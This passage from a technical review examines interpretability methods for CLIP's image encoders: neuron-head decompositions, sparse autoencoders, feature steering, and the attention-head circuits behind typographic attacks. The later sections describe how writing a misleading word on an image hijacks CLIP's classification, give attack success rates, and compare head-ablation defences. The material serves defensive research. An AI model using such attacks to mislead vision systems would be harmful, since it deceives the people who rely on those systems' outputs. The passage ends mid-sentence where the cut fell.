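### Neuron–head pairs in the ResNet

CLIP's ResNets need a different method because only their attention pooling layer can be split exactly into a sum of contributions. Goh and colleagues had simplified that layer by assuming that activations are the same at every location in the image. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* instead uses the actual attention weights. It splits the embedding into contributions from each pair of a last-layer neuron and a pooling head, about 147,000 pairs in OpenAI's RN50x16.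 The argument for pairs is that 48 heads are too few for all the concepts CLIP has learned, so each head mixes several, while a whole neuron's contribution combines its effects through all 48 heads.

Leaving out constant terms, the contribution of neuron $n$ through head $h$ is

$$r^{n,h}(I)=\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i^{h}(I)\,z_{i,n}(I)\Big)\,W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

where $z_{i,n}$ is the neuron's value at location $i$ and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is its row in the head's matrix. The bracket is a single number and the row never changes, so a pair always writes along one line. The paper presents this as an experimental result, with accuracy staying at 70.7% after each pair's contribution is reduced to one direction, but the equation guarantees it. The figures for whole neurons are more informative. One direction per neuron gives 66.9%, two give 69.0% and four give 70.0%, so the heads do send a neuron's signal in usefully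 different directions.

The contributions of most pairs also vary little between images. Keeping the top 20% of pairs and mean-ablating the rest lowered accuracy by only about 5%. Keeping the top 10% of pairs gave nearly 38 points higher accuracy than keeping the top 10% of neurons. Both selections keep the same number of pairs, but selecting a whole neuron keeps all 48 of its routes, including the unimportant ones.

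Neuron 624 responds to butterflies, and its strongest words are "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". When it is paired with head 21, its largest contributions come from images of clothing with butterflies on it. Yet the pair's words are "butterfly", "roses" (negative) and "grizzlies", none of which refers to clothing, and its direction is much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". In the equation, all heads read the same activations from neuron 624, so two of its pairs can rank images differently only because the heads attend to different places. The preference for clothing must therefore come from where head 21 attends, which a caption fitted to a fixed direction cannot show.

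It is unknown how often pairs split a neuron's meaning this neatly. The search for further examples covered six neurons, drawn at random from thirty whose directions closely matched an English word. ChatGPT compared the top images of each neuron and its pairs, and a person checked about five heads per neuron. All six neurons had some pairs with narrower meanings, but many pairs remain polysemantic. The paper also finds far more tight clusters of top images among pairs than among neurons, but this is hard to interpret because there are 48 times as many pairs.

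For segmentation, the method multiplies each neuron's activation map by its head's map of similarity to the class name, then sums over the neuron-head pairs that best match the class. On PASCAL Context, a dataset of everyday scenes with many classes, it reached 26.2 mIoU, against 22.8 for MaskCLIP, an earlier method, on the same encoder. The head maps alone reached 24.7, so more than half of the gain doesn't need the neurons. The best result used 20,000 pairs per class. With only the 100 best-matching pairs, the score was 20.0, which suggests that a close match to the class name is a poor way to find the few pairs that matter. SC-CLIP, which uses a ViT-B/16, reached 40.1.

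The paper also uses pairs to measure how a dataset changes over time. For photographs of cars from different years, it took the five pairs closest to a concept such as "yellow" and calculated how much they contributed relative to the whole embedding. This measure tracked the true shares of yellow cars and convertibles over the years, with average correlations of 0.85 and 0.71. One pass through the encoder also yields scores for thousands of other concepts, but the paper reports correlations for only these two. It doesn't test whether comparing each photograph with the caption "a yellow car" would work as well.

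### Effects outside these sums

Both methods treat the attention weights as fixed, so they miss neurons whose main effect is to change where heads attend. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found such neurons in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16. Fewer than ten neurons in layer 6 create the high-norm tokens that appear in plain background, and these tokens then receive much of the class token's attention. When the team copied the neurons' highest activations to a chosen patch and set the neurons to zero elsewhere, the high-norm token and the attention moved to that patch. Changing random neurons had little effect.

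Setting these neurons to zero everywhere lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%. Moving their activations to an extra token outside the image instead gave an accuracy of 71.3%. The model evidently needs the high-norm token, but not in any particular patch. Similarly, the ResNet's pooling layer attends very strongly to the last location in the grid, and fewer than 18 neurons control how strongly.

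The second-order sum also leaves out routes through more than one later component. A layer-9 neuron's output can pass through one of 12 heads in layer 10 and then one of 12 in layer 11, which adds 144 combinations, not counting routes through MLPs. These longer routes may be the main ones for early neurons. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces CLIP's recognition of a mobile phone from a feature for uniform blue in layer 3 to one for the keypad in layer 6 and one for buttons in layer 7. The second-order sum would leave out the blue feature's contribution to the other two.

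Neurons also affect one another. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that a neuron pushing the image representation towards "dog" might stay inactive when another pushes it towards "frog". If so, an image designed to activate both would fail to fool the model. A concept can also depend on several neurons together. Goh and colleagues approximated "jealous" with a neuron for success and one for grumpy expressions, and captions fitted to each neuron separately would not contain that word.

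## Learning sparse features from the image encoder

A concept that CLIP spreads over several neurons, as it seems to do with "jealous", corresponds to a direction in activation space, and there may be many more such directions than neurons. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but many thousands of nearly perpendicular ones. If each image contains only a few features, a network can give every feature its own nearly perpendicular direction with little interference. Researchers call this superposition, and it would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic.

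There is even less reason to examine individual dimensions of the residual stream, because attention heads and MLPs read from and write to it through matrices that mix all 768. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way to search for meaningful directions there without labels or a prepared list of concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The analyst runs the image encoder over a large set of images, usually ImageNet, and stores the activation vectors from one place in the network. The SAE learns to rewrite each vector $v$ as a sum of a few vectors from a dictionary. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, write this as

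$$\phi(v)=\sigma\big(W_{enc}^{\top}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{dec}^{\top}\phi(v)+b$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ measures how strongly each feature is present, and the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ holds one vector per feature. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and $b$ is a learned offset. In its simplest form, training minimises

$$\lVert v-\hat v\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\phi(v)\rVert_1$$

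where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, adds up the feature activations. Without the penalty, a dictionary larger than the original space could reconstruct everything from meaningless features.

Suppose $v$ is (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary contains (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "snow" and (0.6, 0.8) for "dog in snow". The SAE can represent $v$ as 1.2 of "dog" plus 1.6 of "snow", with a sparsity penalty of 2.8λ, or as 2 of "dog in snow", with a penalty of 2λ. It will tend to use the single feature.

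The L1 penalty also makes activations too small. Suppose a "dog in snow" feature has a true strength of 2 and the SAE gives it an activation of $a$. The loss is $(2-a)^2+\lambda a$, which is lowest at $a=2-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.4$, the activation is 1.8, and a feature whose true strength was below 0.2 would get an activation of zero.

A Top-K SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest activations. However, it allows the same number of features for every image, whether it shows a blank wall or a crowded street. BatchTopK, a common compromise, keeps the $n\times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so a complicated input can have more than $k$ active features.

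Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, use several values of $k$ at once. Their Matryoshka SAE minimises

$$\sum_i\alpha_i\lVert v-\hat v_i\rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat v_i$ is the reconstruction from the $k_i$ most active features, $k_i$ doubles from each level to the next, and the weights $\alpha_i$ set how much each level counts. The few strongest features therefore have to give a rough reconstruction by themselves, while weaker ones refine it. Pach and colleagues also use SAEs with this name, but theirs nest parts of the dictionary: the first small group of features has to reconstruct every input alone, then the first two groups, and so on.

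### What the analyst has to choose

The choice of layer affects how an analyst can label the features. An SAE trained on the final image embedding produces vectors in the joint embedding space, so the analyst can name them directly using captions. Zaigrajew and colleagues took this approach and report over 120 verified concepts. SpLiCE, a related method, uses word embeddings as the dictionary instead of training one. Features from earlier layers usually need labels based on images. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained and released SAEs on the residual stream after every layer of a CLIP ViT-B/32. Joseph also leads development of Prisma, an open-source library for this kind of work on vision transformers.

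The analyst must also choose between the class token, which summarises the image, and the patch tokens, which show where a feature occurs. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE called PatchSAE on all 197 tokens of CLIP's ViT-B/16 after the eleventh of its 12 layers, where patches can still affect the embedding through the last attention step. The same feature was active on the bird in two photographs of hens, while features for "yellow" and "net" were each active in only one. Another feature responded to the written word "MILK".

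PatchSAE has 49,152 features, far too many to inspect by hand, so Lim and colleagues sorted them by how often and how strongly each was active, and by how its activation was spread over ImageNet's classes. They measured this spread with the label entropy, $-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of the feature's activation that comes from class $c$. It is 0 for a feature active on only one class and 0.69 for one split evenly between two. Many features that were rarely active, weak and high in entropy had no recognisable meaning. Among the frequent and strong ones, low entropy often indicated a specific class, and high entropy could indicate a shared visual style.

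Lim and colleagues also compared CLIP before and after adaptation with learned prompts, which are extra tokens trained to improve accuracy on a particular dataset. The adapted model activated mostly the same features, and most of the improvement came from new links between these features and the dataset's classes.

Sparsity trades off against reconstruction. For the output of the MLP in layer 5, Joseph and colleagues' SAE with a strong L1 penalty used 368 features per token and explained 76.8% of the variance. An SAE with a penalty one tenth as large used 1,841 features and explained 98.3%. But the MLP output has only 768 dimensions, so describing it with 1,841 features hardly simplifies it.

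Joseph and colleagues also report that an image patch typically activates 300 to 700 features, compared with 20 to 50 for a word in the language model GPT-2. They infer that vision is less sparse than language. However, the GPT-2 figures come from SAEs that another researcher trained, and changing the sparsity penalty can multiply the number of active features several times. A fair comparison would need SAEs that reconstruct their inputs equally well.

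### Signs of a bad dictionary

Some features never activate after training. The table shows how often this happened in Zaigrajew and colleagues' comparison, which used dictionaries eight times as wide as CLIP's image embedding. "Same prediction" is the share of ImageNet images for which a linear classifier chose the same class from the reconstruction as from the original embedding.

| SAE | Activations at zero | Variance unexplained | Same prediction | Dead features in training |
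|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 64.9% | 0.4% | 99.4% | 0 |
| Top-K, k = 64 | 95.0% | 17.2% | 93.0% | 335 |
| Top-K, k = 256 | 90.0% | 1.1% | 98.7% | 296 |
| Matryoshka, sparse levels weighted more | 82.9% | 0.7% | 98.7% | 4 |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 74.8% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 22 |

The Matryoshka SAEs have few dead features and reconstruct well, but they are less sparse than the Top-K versions. With 82.9% zeros, a dictionary of 6,144 features (the size used for ViT-L/14) has about 1,050 active features describing an embedding of 768 numbers.

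An auxiliary loss can make dead features fire again. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) temporarily activate the dead features that came closest to firing and train them to reconstruct what the active features missed.

With about 30 active features per token, Ro and colleagues' SAE left 9.9% of the variance across all tokens unexplained in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and 17.6% in ViT-L/14, but only 2.1% and 4.2% on the high-norm tokens. These tokens can contribute much of the total variance, so reconstructions of ordinary patches may be worse than the overall figures suggest.

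To find out whether the missing part matters to CLIP, an analyst can replace an activation with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers and measure the classification loss $L$. A common summary is the share of the loss recovered relative to setting the activation to zero:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{intact}}}$$

This percentage can mislead because it depends on how much zeroing the layer's output raises the loss. Using the reconstruction from one of Joseph and colleagues' layer-5 SAEs raised the loss from 3.409 to 3.470, while zeroing raised it to 5.142, so the SAE recovered 96.5%. In layer 1, the SAE's reconstruction raised the loss from 3.414 to 4.521, an increase 18 times as large. The SAE still recovered 91.4%, because zeroing the layer-1 output raised the loss to 16.305.

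For their Top-K SAEs, they list 100% recovery in all 11 layers tested, although these SAEs explained only 68% to 83% of the variance. The intact model's loss in that test was 6.762, barely better than the 6.908 for guessing among 1,000 classes. Leaving CLIP's logit scale out of the calculation could produce such a high loss, and a damaged reconstruction would hardly change a loss that close to guessing. It is safer to also report zero-shot accuracy with and without the SAE.

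A dictionary can also reconstruct well while splitting one concept over many features. It might contain "dog in snow" and "dog on a sofa" but no plain "dog", and removing one of these features would leave the other in place. Pach and colleagues looked for redundancy by comparing the 16 images that most activated each feature. Only 20 of about 75 million feature pairs shared more than half of their combined images. This check can find duplicate features, but it would miss the split in the dog example because the two features would share no images. Comparing the features' decoder vectors is more likely to reveal splits.

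### Scoring features for a single meaning

Pach and colleagues wanted a number for how far a feature sticks to one meaning. Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature:

$$MS=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

Here $\tilde a_n$ is the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of the two images according to a separate encoder, DINOv2. (The printed equation divides by the number of pairs instead, but then a feature active on few images could not reach the high scores in the results.)

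In a test of the score against human judgement, 71 people looked at 1,000 pairs of image sets and chose the set in each pair that seemed more focused on one thing. The majority choice matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was about 56% when the two sets' scores were nearly equal and exceeded 90% when they were far apart.

In OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the best coordinate of the final embedding scored only about 0.01. The best feature in a Matryoshka SAE with as many features as the embedding has coordinates scored 0.82, so the improvement doesn't depend on a larger dictionary. The average score peaked at 0.23 with four times as many features and fell to 0.13 with 64 times as many, although the best feature then scored 1.00. A score of 1.00 means the images a feature fires on have practically identical embeddings, which is easiest to achieve when it fires on only two or three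 near-duplicates.

Stricter sparsity improved the average score but worsened reconstruction. With one active feature per image, the average score was 0.37 and the SAE explained 31.3% of the variance. With 50 active features, the average score was 0.07 and the SAE explained 74.9%.

The contrast with the original coordinates is less informative than it looks. A coordinate takes positive and negative values, so after rescaling, an image in the middle of its range still gets a weight of about 0.5. The score then averages over nearly all pairs of images, whatever the coordinate responds to at its extremes, which would explain why the coordinates average 0.0135 with almost no variation. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most images, so those images get no weight. Measuring similarity with CLIP's ViT-B instead of DINOv2 also narrows the relative gap, with the original coordinates scoring 0.48 and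 the Matryoshka features scoring between 0.54 and 0.62. Scoring both on only their most active images would be fairer.

### Local and global features

A feature labelled "dog" may respond to a patch of fur or to evidence from the whole picture. Ro and colleagues call this difference information scope, and measure it by shifting the image slightly. For each feature, they take the five images that activate it most and cut two crops from each, one patch apart in both directions. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but their positions and some of their surroundings differ. The contextual dependency score is

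$$CDS_j=\frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)},M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big)$$

where the two $M$ terms are feature $j$'s activation maps over the shared patches, each rescaled to sum to one. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the least total movement that turns one map into the other, and $D$ is the diagonal of the shared grid. In ViT-B/16 the shared grid is 13 × 13 and its diagonal about 18.4 patches. A feature whose whole activation jumps three patches would score 0.16, just above the cut-off of 0.14 that Ro and colleagues use for that model.

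Most features stayed in place, but 7,247 of the 24,576 in ViT-B/16 scored above the cut-off. These global features were about 50 times as active on high-norm tokens as on others. High-norm tokens collect information about the whole image and their positions change easily, so this supports interpreting the score as a measure of scope. However, a feature that fires erratically would also score high, and the images that most activate some high-scoring features have little in common.

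Ro and colleagues then removed each group from the patch tokens after the last layer and trained new linear classifiers on the modified tokens. ADE20K is a benchmark for labelling every pixel in a scene.

| Model | ImageNet: intact | local removed | global removed | ADE20K mIoU: intact | local removed | global removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.82% | 64.86% | 75.54% | 25.87 | 11.65 | 26.02 |
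| ViT-L/14 | 80.82% | 78.30% | 81.28% | 26.66 | 13.89 | 26.44 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 px | 80.69% | 82.89% | 82.11% | 24.89 | 15.48 | 24.00 |

Segmentation depends on the local features, but part of that effect may come from their number. The local group is two to six times as large as the global one, and the comparison has no control that removes random groups of matching size. The experiment also doesn't test CLIP's own output, because the image embedding doesn't use the final states of the patches.

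### Steering with features

Joseph and colleagues set a feature to a fixed strength on every patch, ran the rest of the encoder, and compared the resulting embedding with 5,000 words. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes in the words' probabilities. A feature that moves all the probability evenly onto $n$ words scores about $1/n$, so their threshold of 0.10 corresponds to ten words or fewer. In layer 11, 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested (11%) passed, and about 100 moved practically all the probability to one word. A "dragon" feature moved it to a single word, while an "apache" feature spread it over words related to helicopters. In the deeper layers, typically 10 to 15% of features were steerable, and the proportion was similar for the original coordinates, which Joseph and colleagues call neurons.

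Steering the SAE features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for the coordinates. Both figures come from sampling a quarter of the units, or roughly 12,000 features and 192 coordinates. The coordinates therefore reached more words per unit, but the SAE gives access to more concepts because it has 64 times as many units.

Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.5, a language model that receives images through CLIP, using an SAE inserted after layer 22 of the image encoder. They gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the activation of a "pencil" feature on all tokens, the poem began to mention pencils and eventually mentioned nothing else. When they set a "knife" feature to negative values, the model described knives on a cutting board as wooden utensils and then omitted them, though it still mentioned the strawberries beside them.

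They also asked LLaVA for a one-word description while steering each of 1,000 features in turn. Steering raised the similarity between the answer and the feature's top images from 0.212 to 0.259. This increase is about half the difference between the scores for random pairs of images and class names (0.185) and correct pairs (0.283).

Steering shows the effect of forcing a feature on, which may differ from how the model uses that feature. Joseph and colleagues used a strength of 150, and higher strengths changed nothing further, so the feature's vector had presumably overwhelmed everything else in the class token. Only a normalisation and a projection follow layer 11, the last layer. Steering there therefore mostly tests whether the vector points towards a word's caption embedding, and a vector that the encoder never writes could give the same result. Steering with negative activations raises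 a similar doubt, because the SAE cannot produce them from any image.

A feature that fails to steer may still matter to CLIP. Joseph and colleagues suggest that it may work only in combination with other features, or that the vocabulary may lack the right word for it. One feature without a clear target promoted "sand", "desert" and "beach", which suggests a coherent meaning that no single word in the vocabulary captured.

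### Suppressing features and simpler baselines

Removing a feature from images that naturally activate it gives better evidence that the model uses it. Joseph and colleagues did this on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where CLIP had to classify a celebrity's gender without being misled by blond hair. They set to zero the features that were more active on average when the misleading cue was present. In a strict search over thresholds, they looked for gains in both overall and worst-group accuracy. In a relaxed search, they allowed accuracy in other groups to fall by up to 4%. As controls, they removed random features and original coordinates. The table gives the best worst-group accuracy across all layers and SAE versions.

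| Task and search | Intact | Random features | Coordinates | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.78% | 77.78% | 78.89% | 81.11% |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.78% | 78.89% | 80.56% | 86.67% |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.43% | 22.43% | 22.43% | 24.61% |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.43% | 22.59% | 22.43% | 36.60% |

The SAE features beat both controls in every row, so CLIP does depend on something in the directions they remove, but the strict gains are small. CelebA's worst-group accuracies change in steps of 0.56 points, which implies the group has 180 images, so the strict gain there is six more correct answers. It is also the best test-image result among many layers and SAE versions. Still, the best SAE at each of the 12 layers improved on the baseline.

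The original coordinates are a weak baseline, since a concept need not correspond to any one of them. A simpler alternative to the SAE would be to use the same labelled images to compute the average activation with blond hair minus the average without it, and remove that direction. Joseph and colleagues don't test this, so their results don't show that an SAE is necessary for CelebA. An SAE might still be more useful when nobody has labelled the misleading cue in advance, but they relied on such labels to select features.

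They compared their SAE method with Defense-Prefix, a specialised defence against typographic attacks that inserts a learned token before the class name in the caption and leaves the image encoder unchanged. Their method suppresses 495 features in the last layer, about 1% of the dictionary, which lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. The table gives accuracy on three sets of images containing misleading words.

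| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| SAE suppression | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The paper claims state-of-the-art performance, but SAE suppression alone beats Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by one point. The combination is clearly better on one of the three sets. The suppression took 495 features, which suggests that the SAE splits the response to writing very finely. However, some of them may have been included only because the team added any feature whose vector had a cosine above 0.2 with one already selected.

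### Whether another run would find the same features

SAEs that start from different random weights can learn different features and still reconstruct the same activations about equally well. For example, one run might learn separate features for "dog" and "snow", while another learns a single feature for "dog in snow". Neither Joseph and colleagues nor Ro and colleagues report training the same SAE with different random seeds and matching the features across runs.

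Joseph and colleagues' results for different SAEs on the same layer offer indirect evidence. For CelebA, they used five SAEs that differed in sparsity rule or training images. Strict suppression in layer 7 raised worst-group accuracy to between 80.56% and 81.11% with all five, so features related to blond hair are evidently easy to recover. On Waterbirds, the relaxed search in layer 5 reached 36.60% with the L1 SAE and 25.55% with the Top-K SAE, while an SAE trained on Waterbirds gave no improvement. An analyst who had trained only that last SAE might have concluded that layer 5 has no separable background features.

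A direct test would be to train several SAEs that differ only in their random seed, then find each feature's most similar decoder vector in the other SAEs. Features with a close match in every run are safer to interpret individually. If a concept has no stable match, the analyst can still select a group of features for it in each run and check whether removing each group has the same effect.

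## Finding circuits in the image encoder

A sparse feature for writing shows that the image encoder represents written words, but not which components recognise them or carry them to the embedding. To identify those components, researchers have to find a circuit. To show convincingly that they have found one, they need a measurable behaviour, a set of candidate components or connections, an intervention on the chosen ones, and a control in which the same intervention on others has less effect. The control matters because removing random heads can also raise accuracy, as it did in the Waterbirds test.

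Researchers can also disable either the circuit or everything outside it. The circuit is necessary if removing it removes the behaviour. If the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is disabled, the circuit is sufficient, and researchers call it faithful. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary if other heads supply the same information.

### Written words as a test case

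Most circuit research on CLIP concerns typographic attacks, because they are easy to produce and their successes are easy to count. Goh and colleagues described the attack on OpenAI's ResNets in 2021. Writing "trash" on photographs made the model assign the corresponding class in 95.4% of cases, although the letters changed only 7.59% of the pixels.

*Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) trained a projection matrix to separate written from visual information. It showed that the two are at least partly separable, but did not identify which heads or neurons add the written information. The paper's test photographs, which show everyday objects labelled with the wrong name on sticky notes, are still a standard benchmark called Disentangling.

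The attack works much better with some words than others. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, tried 29 words on an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. Writing a single large "orange" on an image changed the top answer to that class for 56.5% of images. The rate was 22.7% for "zebra", 1.7% for "wing" and zero for "projectile". They then searched for circuits using only 13 words that worked well, so their results cover successful attacks but not everything the encoder does with writing.

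### Heads that attend to text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) were the first to trace the attack to particular heads. They used five OpenCLIP models, ranging in size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG, and made an attack dataset by printing a wrong class name at a random place on each image in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

To find where the written word becomes available, they first trained two linear classifiers on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word. Object accuracy rose gradually through the network, while word accuracy stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and ended above 99% in every model. Attention steps tended to raise both accuracies and MLP steps tended to lower them, so the team limited the search to attention heads.

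Next, they scored each head by how much of its attention goes to text. They took 10,000 photographs with little writing in them and added text at the bottom centre. For one image $x$, the score of head $i$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{t}\mathbb{1}(t)\,A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_{t}A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}$$

where $A_{i,\ell,t}(x)$ is the attention from the class token to patch $t$, and $\mathbb{1}(t)$ is 1 for patches in the text region and 0 elsewhere. Adding this up over all images gives the ranking. Neither sum includes the attention the class token pays to itself. Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the class token, 0.4 to the text and 0.1 to other patches. Its score is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. A head that gives 0.95 to the class token, 0.04 to the text and 0.01 to the rest also scores 0.8, although it copies a tenth as much from the text. A head that always looks at the bottom of the picture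 would score high too, whether or not there were any words there.

The score therefore only sets the order in which the team tested heads. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they switched off one head at a time by setting its output at the class token to zero, then measured accuracy on attacked and ordinary ImageNet-100 images. They kept a head switched off if this improved accuracy under attack, and switched it back on otherwise. The search stopped when ordinary accuracy had fallen by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row had not improved accuracy under attack.

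The unusually high scores all occurred in the second half of the layers, and the classifiers' accuracy for the written word began to climb only after those heads. In ViT-B, the top-ranked head was layer 6, head 5 (counting from zero). It attends more to the patches and less to the class token when an image contains writing. On the supposedly text-free images, its attention fell into two clusters, and the images in the higher one contained watermarks and copyright tags. Its attention to the patches distinguished attacked from ordinary images fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

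The table shows the effect on ImageNet-100. In the "Blurred" baseline, a text detector finds the writing and a filter blurs it before the image reaches CLIP, so no circuit is involved.

| Model | Heads removed | Ordinary images: intact | ablated | Attacked images: intact | ablated | blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 74.36% | 75.00% | 46.94% | 66.84% | 68.52% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 79.76% | 79.52% | 51.90% | 72.22% | 75.12% |
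| ViT-H | 24 | 83.74% | 83.40% | 54.08% | 75.34% | 79.98% |
| ViT-g | 29 | 83.24% | 82.58% | 46.70% | 68.76% | 79.56% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 85.06% | 84.72% | 61.90% | 78.64% | 80.84% |

The small drop in accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images is partly due to the stopping rule. The drop was also small on datasets that the search didn't use, which give a fairer estimate. The largest drops were in ViT-L, which lost 1.17 points on photographs of food and 1.74 on types of aircraft.

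Hufe and colleagues report that the ViT-L circuit contains 29 of 288 heads. But ViT-L/14 has 384 heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers, and a total of 288 would mean only 12 per layer. Either the published total is wrong or they searched only three quarters of the heads.

Their comparisons don't include removing equal numbers of random heads, but they do have another kind of causal evidence: they could turn the effect up and down. In the circuit's heads, they set the class token's attention to itself to $\alpha$ and rescaled its attention to the patches to sum to $1-\alpha$. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, CLIP became less likely to predict the written word and more likely to predict the object. This is strong evidence that these heads carry the word from the patches to the class token, but other heads may do so too.

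### Scoring heads without a search

Testing heads one at a time is slow and requires labelled images. Building the ViT-L circuit this way took about six and a half hours on one GPU. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) replaced the search with a single score per head. Scoring takes 14 seconds for ViT-L/14. Their method needs no class labels, but it requires knowing where the text is in each image, so they add the text themselves.

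Their score considers what a head copies as well as where it looks. Let $v_j$ be the vector the head would copy from patch $j$, $A_j$ the attention it gives that patch, and $o=\sum_j A_jv_j$ its output at the class token. They draw a random direction $u$ in the head's output space and ask how the output along $u$ would change if the head's raw attention score for patch $j$, called $s_j$ here, rose slightly:

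$$\frac{\partial (o\cdot u)}{\partial s_j}=A_j\,(v_j-o)\cdot u$$

They keep only positive values and average them separately over the text patches and the other patches. They then divide the text average by the sum of the two averages. A head's final score is the mean of this ratio over many random directions and images.

Liu and colleagues describe the random directions as lottery tickets, some of which happen to match a concept such as "written word". Averaging over them removes most of what is special about any one direction, however. For directions drawn from a symmetric normal distribution, the mean of the positive part of $A_j(v_j-o)\cdot u$ is proportional to

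$$A_j\,\lVert v_j-o\rVert$$

which contains no concept. (The published score averages ratios, so this holds only approximately for the final number.) The result is close to an attention score that gives extra weight to patches whose content differs from the head's overall output. This would explain why repeating the procedure with new random directions gave practically the same results for ViT-B/16. It also points to a blind spot. A head that already gives all its attention to one text patch has $v_j=o$ there, so the patch gets a score of zero.

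The team compared heads within each layer and selected those more than one standard deviation above the layer's mean. In the selected heads, they forced the class token to attend only to itself. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 attack images, changing about 15 heads this way raised ViT-H/14's accuracy from 53.4% to 76.2%. A stricter threshold selected only four heads and still raised accuracy to 66.5%, more than half of the improvement.

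The table compares the two methods using the accuracies that Hufe and colleagues reported for their own circuits. PAINT is another set of photographs with sticky notes.

| Model | RTA-100: Hufe | Liu | Disentangling: Hufe | Liu | PAINT: Hufe | Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 68.3% | 68.7% | 85.0% | 88.3% | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 71.0% | 68.9% | 60.6% | 68.3% | 76.4% | 68.9% |
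| ViT-H/14 | 68.3% | 76.2% | 72.2% | 82.2% | 70.9% | 75.7% |
| ViT-g/14 | 62.0% | 68.8% | 67.2% | 81.7% | 71.8% | 75.7% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 72.9% | 75.7% | 68.3% | 72.8% | 69.1% | 79.6% |

The newer method does better in 13 of the 15 comparisons. Its reported average lead of 6.1 points comes from a comparison in which the older method used only 0.1% of ImageNet's training images. The lead is about 4.6 points against the original results above. Two of the three test sets have fewer than 200 images, so a gap of one or two points on them may amount to two or three images.

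The procedure had much less effect on the image encoders of current language models. Across seven versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, accuracy on questions about attacked images rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points. These models read all the patch tokens, so words kept out of one summary token can still affect the answer through the others. Hufe and colleagues had anticipated this problem for LLaVA. They tried to avoid it by setting the selected heads' outputs to zero at every position, but had to choose those heads using the first visual token as a stand-in for the missing class token.

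*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, replaces the random directions with learned ones. The team trains a network similar to an SAE, with a separate encoder for each head, and gives each head two scores based on the features found. The first is the average similarity, as measured by CLIP, between the images that activate a feature. A low score is meant to indicate a text feature, because the images that activate a feature for a written word have only the word in common, while those that activate a feature for Siamese cats look alike. A feature with no coherent meaning would also get a low score, so it helps that the second score again measures how much text patches contribute.

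The follow-up also suppresses a head only when its output at the class token is unusually large compared with its output on text-free images. This makes sense if reading heads produce little output without text, as layer 6, head 5 mostly does. The paper reports gains of up to 46.9% under attack, with a loss of at most 1% on ordinary images.

### Tracing connections

Żukowska and colleagues' method, Vi-CD, searches for the connections between components, or edges, which a list of heads doesn't show. An edge runs from a sender (a head, an MLP or the encoder's input) to any later component that reads the residual stream. To keep the search manageable, they treat all heads in a layer as a single receiver. Counting the edge types they list then gives 2,041 possible edges in an encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads. Because receiving heads are grouped, a circuit can show which head sent output to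 the heads in layer 9, but not which of them used it.

The search is a form of activation patching that uses two versions of each image. To find the circuit for an attack, the first version $x$ has the misleading word and the second version $\tilde x$ is the same picture without it. Component $v$ then receives

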